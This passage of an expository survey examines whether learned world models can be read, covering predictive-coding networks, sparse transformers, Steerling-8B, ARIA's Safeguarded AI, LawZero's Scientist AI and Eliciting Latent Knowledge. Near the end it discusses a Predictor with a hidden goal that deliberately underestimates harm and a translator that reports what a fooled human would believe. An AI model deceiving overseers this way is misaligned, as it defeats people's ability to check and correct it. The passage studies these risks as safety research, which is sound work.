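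As with learned renderers, another network could store mixtures of the beliefs and make the same predictions, and the prior may not rule this out. Suppose two beliefs have the values 3 and 4, and the other network stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2, or about 4.95 and 0.71. If the prior is the same bell curve centred on zero for both beliefs, it penalizes both networks equally, because 3² + 4² and 4.95² + 0.71² both come to 25. Rao and Ballard also tried a prior that favours having only a few strongly active units, which rules out most of these mixtures. This helps a reader by making the features more distinct, but they still have no labels.

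### Do higher levels learn anything like concepts?

The 1999 network had only two levels of learned features. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) tested a much more powerful design in *Local learning is all you need*. Each level is a small neural network that encodes the level below and predicts its future activity. They trained the model on videos of natural scenes, with no learning signals passing between levels.

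They then compared it with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. After reweighting the network's features to fit the scans, they tested whether pictures that produced similar activity in the network also produced similar activity in the brain. They ran this test in seven visual regions, for the predictive network and for two standard image-recognition networks. The predictive network matched the brain significantly better than the standard networks in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

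So predictive learning can produce higher levels that resemble the higher visual areas. This is encouraging for the theory, but it doesn't help much with reading the model, because a network and a brain can both represent dogs as more similar to cats than to cars without anyone knowing which units represent dogs.

### From five layers to a thousand

Most work on scaling uses a simpler kind of predictive-coding network that classifies images. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, found that with five layers these networks did as well as ones trained by backpropagation, but with 18 they fell far behind. During training, the correct label enters at the last layer, and the error has to pass through all the others to reach the first. If each layer passed on half of it, about a millionth would be left after 20 layers.

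Researchers have since found several ways round this. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) trained 128-layer networks by rescaling the signals in each layer according to the network's width and depth. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) reached the same depth by connecting the output error directly to selected layers. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) mentions residual networks of 1,000 layers, trained with another method.

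These very deep networks have mostly learned easy tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the networks used on harder images are shallower. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used ten layers for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) joined a few layers into a loop, which the network can go round as many times as necessary while errors travel only a short way.

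| Source | Layers | Images | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinchetti and colleagues | 5 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Pinchetti and colleagues | 9 | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Pinchetti and colleagues | 18 | CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 93.2% |
| Innocenti and colleagues | 128 | Handwritten digits | about 98% | – |
| Innocenti and colleagues | 128 | Clothing | about 89% | – |
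| Kerjan and colleagues | 10 | ImageNet (right label in top five) | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Salvatori and Forasassi | Loop of 2, plus an encoder | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | – |

Salvatori and Forasassi also trained a looped language model on simple stories and on Wikipedia text. It did about as well as the same looped network trained with conventional gradients. But it had only 8.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

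### Larger networks look more ordinary

These classifiers have lost some of what made Rao and Ballard's 1999 network readable. Its predictions ran from causes down to the image, but in most of the scaled classifiers predictions run from the image towards the label, as signals do in an ordinary network.

When such a classifier receives a new image without a label, nothing conflicts with its predictions, so each unit takes the value that the previous layer predicts for it and every error is zero. Pinchetti and colleagues point out that the result is the same as a single forward pass through an ordinary network. The error units therefore can't help someone who wants to know why the network chose a label. In the worked example, by contrast, an error of 1 remained because the input and the prior favored different values.

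The learning can become ordinary too. For networks without nonlinear steps, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, start from the result that predictive coding in effect minimises

L / s

where L is the usual squared error. With one hidden layer and one output, s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. If there are 1,000 hidden units with output weights of about 1/1,000, s is about 1.001, and dividing by it changes almost nothing. In suitably scaled networks that are much wider than they are deep, the weight changes therefore approach those of backpropagation. Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers gave similar results at large widths. Such networks will probably learn much the same features as ordinary ones, with the same difficulties for a reader.

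The looped networks reach an answer gradually, which gives a reader more to examine. Salvatori and Forasassi trained one to solve Sudoku puzzles. It took more rounds on puzzles that need a longer chain of deductions (rank correlation 0.85), as if it were making the deductions one after another. A person could watch the cells change and compare them with a human solution. But the timing alone doesn't show that the network makes the same deductions, and in a more accurate version the correlation was only 0.32.

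### How long would it take to read a cortex?

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, connected by something like 150 trillion synapses. That is about 17 million synapses for every parameter in the looped language model.

Reading the neurons at ten seconds each, the rate used for Cyc's rules, would take about 22,000 working years, or a little over two years for a team of 10,000 people. Reading the synapses at one second each would take 21 million working years, or about 2,100 years for the same team.

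These figures may be too high, since neurons often work in groups. If every hundred neurons formed one meaningful part, there would be 160 million parts, and one person would need about 220 working years to look at each for ten seconds. AI systems could also share the work. But ten seconds was enough for a rule in Cyc because the rule was written in words, whereas a reader might look at an unnamed neuron for ten hours without learning what it represents.

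### Byrnes's picture of an unlabelled world model

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that naming learned code would scale, develops this point in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays that he began in 2022. Byrnes argues that the cortex starts out knowing almost nothing about the world and learns its model during life. The model is a huge collection of patterns in what the senses deliver, patterns in those patterns, and so on. None of them has a label. With invented numbers, an entry might look like this:

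```
pattern 500213 = pattern 48112, then pattern 310094,
                 usually during pattern 77905
```

This entry could mean "the kettle clicks off and someone gets up, usually at breakfast", but a reader can't tell that without looking up three more patterns, each defined by others. If every pattern refers to three others and there are ten levels above the raw input, following every reference leads to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries at the bottom, though many would be repeats.

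Unlike McDermott's network about happiness, which had misleading names to remove, this one has no names. It is structurally readable to some extent, because a person can follow any one reference. The lowest patterns are tied to the senses, so a person could also study when a higher pattern is active, as researchers do with artificial neurons. But Byrnes argues that someone would have to do this for an enormous number of patterns, many of which may match no word in any language.

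This argument about what a brain-like AI would contain is untested, because nobody has built one. It doesn't depend on predictive coding being correct, since any method that learns a large model from raw input, without being given names for the model's variables, would leave people with much the same task of interpreting it.

### What would make the task easier?

A cell's location in the cortex is a clue to what it does. The visual areas are at the back of the head in nearly everyone, because long-range connections mostly form before birth and later learning makes mainly local changes. A reader who finds an unknown cell there can guess that it has something to do with sight. This narrows the search a great deal but still leaves hundreds of millions of cells to sort out.

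Fixed wiring is limited evidence of fixed meaning, because an ordinary neural network also has fixed wiring and learns only by changing the strengths of its connections, yet the same function can end up in different places each time someone trains it. Designers of an artificial system could restrict communication between modules more than biology does, allowing only narrow channels that people could monitor. It isn't clear how narrow the channels could be before the system became less flexible.

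Much of the cortex also repeats a similar layered circuit. If neuroscientists worked out what that circuit computes, they could apply the answer almost everywhere in the cortex. Under predictive coding, the answer would be a few equations like the one for the single unit. These would describe how the cortex updates its beliefs, but what it has learned would still be in the individual connections.

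Neuroscientists have read some of those contents. They have known for decades that many cells in the first visual area respond to edges at particular angles. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reconstructed the faces that macaques were looking at from the activity of only about 200 neurons. They found that the cells responded to gradual differences in the shape and appearance of a face, which shows that even a fairly high-level code can be simple. It helped that researchers can measure faces and show an animal thousands of them, but they have no comparable measurements for what someone expects from a job interview.

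### Does the cortex do predictive coding at all?

Rao and Ballard's network reproduced an effect found in the visual cortex, where many cells respond less when a line extends beyond the area they cover. But neighbouring cells that inhibit each other could produce similar responses, and part of the model's mathematics can be rewritten as this kind of inhibition. The effect therefore can't show that higher areas send predictions to lower ones.

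Gütlin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree on how to state the theory mathematically. They list six requirements that most would accept, including separate groups of neurons for predictions and errors. Their main network meets all six, and so do two versions closer to the 1999 model, which subtract the prediction from the input. These two versions fitted the early visual areas well and the higher areas poorly. The standard image-recognition networks matched the brain significantly better than they did in 21 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. This counts against literal subtraction throughout the visual cortex, although a different training method might have improved the fit.

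The main network's good match to the brain isn't conclusive either, because two versions that let learning signals pass between levels, as backpropagation does, also matched it well. They beat the standard networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and lost in 2. Different learning rules can produce similar representations. Other theories, including the one based on recursive cortical networks, explain the same cortical circuits differently.

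Until this dispute is resolved, someone trying to read a real cortex can't tell whether a given cell represents a belief, an error or something else. The builders of an artificial predictive-coding network already know which units represent beliefs and which represent errors.

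## Does the opacity come from neural networks or from the complexity of the world?

If Byrnes is right that an unlabelled world model would be hard to read whichever algorithm learned it, neural networks are not the source of the opacity.

### The argument from human text

Writers on the online forum LessWrong often complain that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", huge tables of numbers that nobody understands. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the writer 1a3orn replied that the tables are hard to read because of what the model has learned. A model that predicts all kinds of human text has to represent everything people write about, including things that have never existed. 1a3orn therefore predicted that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be no simpler.

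The essay also argues that matrices may be the most readable option. Brains and the most capable AI systems both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and decades of work on other designs produced nothing comparable. Among such systems, today's neural networks are relatively easy to study, because they run in a fixed order and anyone with the file can look up every weight. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and even measuring the strength of one connection can be a major task. This is a good argument about the systems we know, but it doesn't rule out a design that nobody has built.

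Testing the prediction requires an explicit model that predicts text as well as a transformer does. The probabilistic circuits of Zhang and colleagues predict text much less well than neural networks do, so if people found the circuits easier to read, that might only be because they had learned less.

Byrnes made a related argument in 2025 with the example of tires, which are usually black. Either programmers write such facts into an AI's source code or the AI learns them. If programmers write them, the code becomes enormous, as Cyc's did, because the facts have so many exceptions (muddy tires don't look black). If the AI learns them, people may understand the learning algorithm perfectly, but what the AI has learned has no labels. Byrnes also doesn't think the model could be small. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and a model with only 175,000 would have fewer than nine for each of the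 20,000 words an average adult knows.

But learned models can differ greatly in how much a reader knows about their parts. One commenter replied to Byrnes that people might have hoped for an algorithm that gives each concept a known format and a known job, even if there were a billion of them. AXIOM's interaction clusters are a small example. They have no names, but a reader knows that each one predicts a reward and a motion. Learned parts can also get names afterwards, as LILO's functions did. So although an AI will have to learn most of a large world model, the result needn't be as hard to understand as a matrix.

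### Must a good predictor be complicated?

A theorem by Shane Legg makes the link between a complex world and a complex model precise. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that predict the next digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The theorem is:

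if p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof takes any predictor p and builds a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what p predicts. If p predicts 1 for the first digit, the first digit is 0. p therefore gets every digit wrong. The program for this sequence is p with a few extra instructions to flip its answers. If p is 1,000 bits long and the instructions take 50 bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050 bits.

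In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth uses the theorem to question the hope for an elegant, fully understood program for general intelligence. The procedure for training a language model is fairly simple, but the trained model, which is what people use, has to be complicated to pick up a wide range of new patterns from the text it is given. Wyeth adds that a perfectly compressed model looks like random noise, because any visible pattern could be used to shorten it further. On this view, a short program for intelligence would learn and rewrite itself until it looked like noise too. Wyeth labels the essay "intuitive speculation".

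The theorem doesn't imply this outcome. It concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, including one built to defeat them, and the real world probably isn't built to defeat predictors. Legg also proves that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts zero makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

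A longer model takes more time to read, but it can still be organized in a way people can understand. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits. Nearly all of that length stores one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that never stop producing digits. The rest is a short procedure that runs all programs of up to n bits, waits until that many of them have produced enough digits, and predicts with one that matches the sequence so far. This design is easy to understand however large n is, although no general method can compute the number.

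Wyeth's point about noise applies only to models that are as short as possible. Designers can make a model longer than necessary so that people can follow it, much as programmers add comments to their code.

### Compact models with negative probabilities

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how much a simulated environment for testing AI agents can leave out before an agent could notice. They derive a trade-off between how compact a world model is and how interpretable it is.

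Rosas gives the example of a robot that can shuffle a deck of cards or move the top card to the bottom, but sees only whether the top card is red or black. A full model has a state for every order of the deck, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. If the robot always shuffles before it has gone through the whole deck, a model only needs to count the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes at most 27 × 27 = 729 states. After 10 red and 6 black cards, the next card is red with probability 16/36, or about 0.44. Here the smaller model is also much easier to read.

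However, merging states that behave identically doesn't always give the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues show that some models can be made even smaller by allowing quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but can be negative. Rosas illustrates this with a three-sided coin. Suppose sides a, b and c have quasi-probabilities of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.6 (these numbers are invented). To someone who can't tell b from c, it is a fair coin, because −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5. To someone who can't tell a from b, it is a biased coin with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. But nobody could toss the three-sided coin itself, because a real event can't have a negative probability.

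Another invented example shows how negative numbers save space. An agent can set two lights in a box to any of the four combinations of on and off. It can then look at only one of them, after which both go off. An ordinary model needs four states. With quasi-probabilities, three are enough (neither light on, only the first, only the second), because

both = first + second − neither

The probability that the first light is on is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and for the second it is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the predictions are correct. But the model has no state in which both lights are on, so a reader can't match what it contains to a situation in the box.

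The trade-off is limited in two ways. Rosas and colleagues require the model to reproduce the environment's behaviour exactly, and the opacity comes from the negative numbers rather than from compactness. If a model's states may contain only information from the past, the smallest model is unique and uses ordinary probabilities. The card counter is a model of this kind.

### What a better format can change

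Byrnes agrees that fewer unlabelled parameters are better, but considers this a minor advantage. Byrnes would call a system with a trillion unlabelled parameters inscrutable, and also one that does the same task with only a billion. In a discussion with another researcher, Byrnes compared an image-recognition network of 100 million weights with a program that does the same job in five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. Byrnes wrote that the program was less inscrutable, but not by a huge margin.

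The reading times are not very different either. At ten seconds a line, the program would take about seven working years, and at one second each, the weights would take 14. But a line can tell a reader much more than a weight can. Suppose a function ends with its only return statement:

```
return min(v831, 10)
```

Nobody may know what v831 stands for, but the function clearly never returns more than 10.

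The other researcher argued that people can prove things about code more easily than about a neural network, because code consists of discrete parts, and that they can automatically transform code into a clearer program with the same results. Byrnes replied that no transformation could make the program very simple, because people recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object and the program would have to distinguish them too. Byrnes also doubted that proofs could cover what an AI does in the real world.

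The same researcher gave an example in which a network is harder to read than it needs to be. Modular arithmetic works like a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2. In Python, this takes one line:

```
(a + b) % 12
```

A neural network trained on this kind of addition learned a Fourier method, which uses waves instead. In a simplified version, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(30° × (a + b − c))

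For 9 + 5, the score is highest at c = 2, where the angle is 360° and the cosine is 1. The real network combines several waves.

Both methods give the same answers, so the complexity of the task can't explain why one is harder to read. Matrices are only part of the explanation, because the Fourier method would still be harder to follow than the one-line version even if somebody wrote it in Python. Byrnes objects that the example is unrepresentative, since the one-line version has no unlabelled parameters and no AI could do a real-world task without them. The objection is reasonable, because the example proves that a network can be needlessly obscure, but we can't use it to estimate how much of a large network's obscurity is needless.

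### Networks with most of their weights removed

Researchers usually study a finished network by training a second one, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method has produced millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

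Explaining how features combine to produce an answer is harder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that one method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of links to explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic's circuit tracing produces clearer graphs and works on commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier words the model uses, and it needs a separate analysis for each prompt.

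Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. When a sparse model and an ordinary one predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

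This comparison keeps the subject matter and predictive ability the same, so it is good evidence that opacity doesn't depend only on the complexity of the world. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a later part of the model copies the type to the end of the text.

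Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so two brackets among 40 words and symbols give the same average as one among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model did make mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

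Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had chosen ones that looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao's team had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, 1a3orn's prediction could still be right for models as capable as GPT-4.

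*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models. An algorithm learned these weights, but they are no longer unlabelled parameters once a person explains them correctly.

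### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs built named concepts into a language model with about 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that before choosing its words, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum:

state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 known concepts, each with a name, and many more unknown ones. The score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and a remainder. If "fever" scores 8, for example, 5 might come from known concepts, 2 from unknown ones and 1 from the remainder.

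Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues tested models across a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the penalty for adding concepts stayed small and that their measures of interpretability improved as models grew. Topic models that predicted better, by contrast, tended to get lower interpretability scores from people. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a language model rather than a person judged how well Steerling's concepts matched their names.

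People did check some of the names, which a language model had written. Nine annotators looked at lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts. They reported a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and an incoherent list in 17%. In a second round, annotators rated names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The word lists came from the training text, so the study shows that the names suit that text, but not that Steerling activates a concept only when its name applies.

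The concept layer also contains only 4% of the model's parameters. A reader can see which concepts made the word "fever" more likely, but not how the other 96% of the parameters produced those concepts.

### Correcting a network's mistakes

Knowing what a network represents doesn't guarantee that people can correct it. Basu and colleagues tested several ways of correcting networks on 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard. Steerling detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65. A simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal activity could distinguish hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, so Qwen contained much more information about hazards than it used.

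| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activity shifted towards that of correct cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones. The sparse features had no effect, and the best method left three quarters of the mistakes uncorrected.

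These tests could have been stronger. The sparse autoencoder was trained on only the 400 cases and used an average of 1,455 features at once, so its descriptions were not very sparse. In Steerling, a statistical procedure chose the 20 concepts to change in each case, so we can't tell whether a person choosing them by name would have done better. Basu and colleagues describe all of Steerling's named concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% of them under medicine.

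AXIOM's designers had more success when they removed colour from one calculation, but the games AXIOM played were simple, and the designers had decided in advance where it would store colour. None of these studies compared how well people understood an explicit model and a neural network that did the same task equally well. Byrnes's image-recognition example could be turned into such an experiment. One group would get the Python program and the other the network, each with the best available tools for inspecting it. Both groups would try to trace a mistake, predict the output for new pictures and make a correction without breaking anything else.

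## What would a readable world model contribute to AI safety?

If people could read an AI's world model, they could check a plan before the AI carried it out. For example, if the model predicted that opening a valve would flood a village, someone could keep the valve shut. This works only if the model is accurate, people know which variable represents the flood, and the AI cannot act without the check. Several proposals for safe AI try to meet these conditions in very different ways.

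### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches they called guaranteed safe AI. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct.

Suppose an AI controls the drain of a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. According to the world model, rain raises the level by at most 1 metre an hour, and an open drain lowers it by 2. The AI opens the drain for an hour whenever the level is 8 metres or more. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

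The verifier can prove this by showing that the level never passes 9 metres. If the level is below 8 metres, an hour of rain leaves it below 9. If it is between 8 and 9, the open drain lowers it by at least 1 metre despite the rain, so it ends at 8 or less. A tank that starts at or below 9 metres therefore stays at or below 9 whatever pattern the rain follows, and no amount of testing could cover every pattern.

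Sometimes the verifier can only put an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the model also allows for cloudbursts heavier than 1 metre an hour, with a probability of one in a million in any hour. The probability of an overflow in a year (8,760 hours) is then at most about 0.9%.

The AI that controls the drain could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can prove that it opens the drain at every level from 8 to 9 metres. The proof would also still work if somebody renamed the variable for the level to v7, because the verifier uses only the model's form. But to write the specification, a person has to know that v7 is the level, and a person also has to judge whether 1 metre an hour is realistic.

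The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. Ammann points out in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that large-scale verification concentrates trust in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully. This leaves much less to read, because a person can skip the proof and the controller and concentrate on a line such as "at most 1 metre an hour".

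Ammann wants people and AI agents to write the models together, in a common mathematical language that can express differential equations, graphical models and several other formats. Auditing tools would flag hidden assumptions and unusual cases. While the system runs, a monitor would compare new observations with the model, though in the tank example it might not give a warning until the cloudburst began. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

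### Why ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's first thesis, from early 2024, proposed a programme to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme also aimed to use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next phase of its machine-learning work, which would have paid a team to develop AI with the skills this approach needs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of these skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase to its mathematical tools and widened their purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware.

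ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, at a time when it still seemed possible that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the second thesis, from May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

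None of these reasons is that readable world models proved impossible. But the change means the programme will produce less evidence about them in the near future, because its first demonstrations will mostly concern computers. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

Ammann notes that verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers in an earlier American military research programme. The tests were on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Verification proofs take so much work that they have been hard to extend to larger systems, but Ammann expects AI tools to change this.

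People can prove a lot about code because they wrote the programming language definition and the processor manual that specify what each instruction does. But a proof covers only the property being proved. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that its answers are correct.

The proof assumes that the rain never exceeds 1 metre an hour, but no manual specifies how hard it can rain. If 3 metres fall in an hour when the tank is at 7.9 metres, the drain stays shut and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, because its conclusion depends on that assumption. Rainfall records can show that the assumption is false, but they can't show that it will hold next year.

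Machine checking is still an advantage of explicit models, even those too large for anyone to read. A computer can look for contradictions between rules, as researchers did with Wikidata, and search for a sequence of events that breaks the specification. It can also repeat every check after each edit. But these checks can't show whether a variable named "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians.

### Scientist AI

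The research organisation LawZero wants to build a system that answers questions about the world without having goals of its own. In its design, Scientist AI, every variable is a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability of each statement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05.

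The training data distinguish facts from claims. Measurements, proved theorems and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else enters as a communication act, a record that somebody said something. The truth of what they said is a latent variable. Suppose a company writes that its drug lowers blood pressure. If such claims are true 30% of the time, and the company would write this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, then the probability that the drug works is

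0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66

A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on a question. If somebody asks whether the drug will pass its trial, the Explainer might propose "the drug lowers blood pressure". If this statement has a 0.66 chance of being true, and the Predictor gives the drug a 0.8 chance of passing when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, the answer is 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.56. The user can see the statement as well as the answer, so a doctor who finds the 0.8 too optimistic can dispute that figure. But the figures come from a neural network, so they may have an amortization gap, and nobody can trace how the network arrived at them.

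Writing each variable as a sentence that people can read may not solve the naming problem, because the network could treat "the drug lowers blood pressure" as meaning "experts say that it does". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a wrong meaning would be hard to sustain, because each statement has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims from many sources. This is plausible, since training on two tasks at once removed many shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems. But Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption that researchers should test, and report no tests of it.

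Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of some specified harm with and without the answer. It refuses if the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a threshold that its designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the figure. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75.

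### Could the Predictor itself be dangerous?

A Predictor with a hidden goal might deliberately underestimate harm. To avoid creating one, Bengio and colleagues rule out any training signal that depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. They then prove a limit on the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

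The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 wrongly approved messages. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

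They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors could easily share a cause. A network that has learned to treat every friendly message as harmless might make all 10,000 errors, and such a network might not be rare. According to the paper, neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would show that R is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

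The argument also leaves out misuse by people and harm from honest mistakes. The paper lists what a method for sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, so Scientist AI is still a design, and nobody can test how readable it is.

### Translating between two models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines how people could get an AI to tell them what it knows. It models the AI and a human as two Bayesian networks with different nodes, and looks for a way to translate from one to the other. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera that a thief might fool. They train a translator to answer "Is the diamond there?"

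| Situation | Translator that reports what the AI knows | Translator that predicts what a person would think |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera fooled | No | Yes |

People can supply correct answers for the first two situations, but not for the third, because they too believe the false camera image. Training could therefore produce either translator. Giving the AI an explicit Bayesian network doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to identify which node represents the diamond being gone.

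Scientist AI addresses part of this problem by treating "the diamond is there" and "a guard would say that the diamond is there" as separate statements, so people can ask about the first. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might also contain knowledge it can't express in words, and they don't claim to have fully solved the problem.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation must exist. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and both models give these the same probabilities. Each model also has a latent variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, a condition called mediation. Bob's latent is then guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever one he uses, if and only if the value of hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This second condition is called redundancy, and it is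 necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions, since two distant samples each reveal it and have almost nothing else in common, and the theorem has an approximate version for such cases. But many pairs of observations have no latent that meets both conditions, and people would still have to work out which word goes with which latent. The theorem may also not apply to the vault, where the AI can predict things that people can't.

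### Ruthenis's standalone world model

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis builds on this work in *Research Agenda* (2025), a plan to build a powerful world model with no agent attached. People would read it to learn things they need, such as how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis expects reading the model to be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

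The plan depends on compression. In a natural latent, the high-level variable holds the information that the low-level parts share. The shortest description of a large and varied data set would store this information only once, so Ruthenis expects a good enough compression process to find the abstractions. The process would measure length in a human-readable language, such as Python. If it needed unfamiliar concepts, it would have to define them in Python first, and the shortest definitions should proceed in simple steps. A page of 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits, whereas a neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million. The process would therefore use the network only if no short definition worked.

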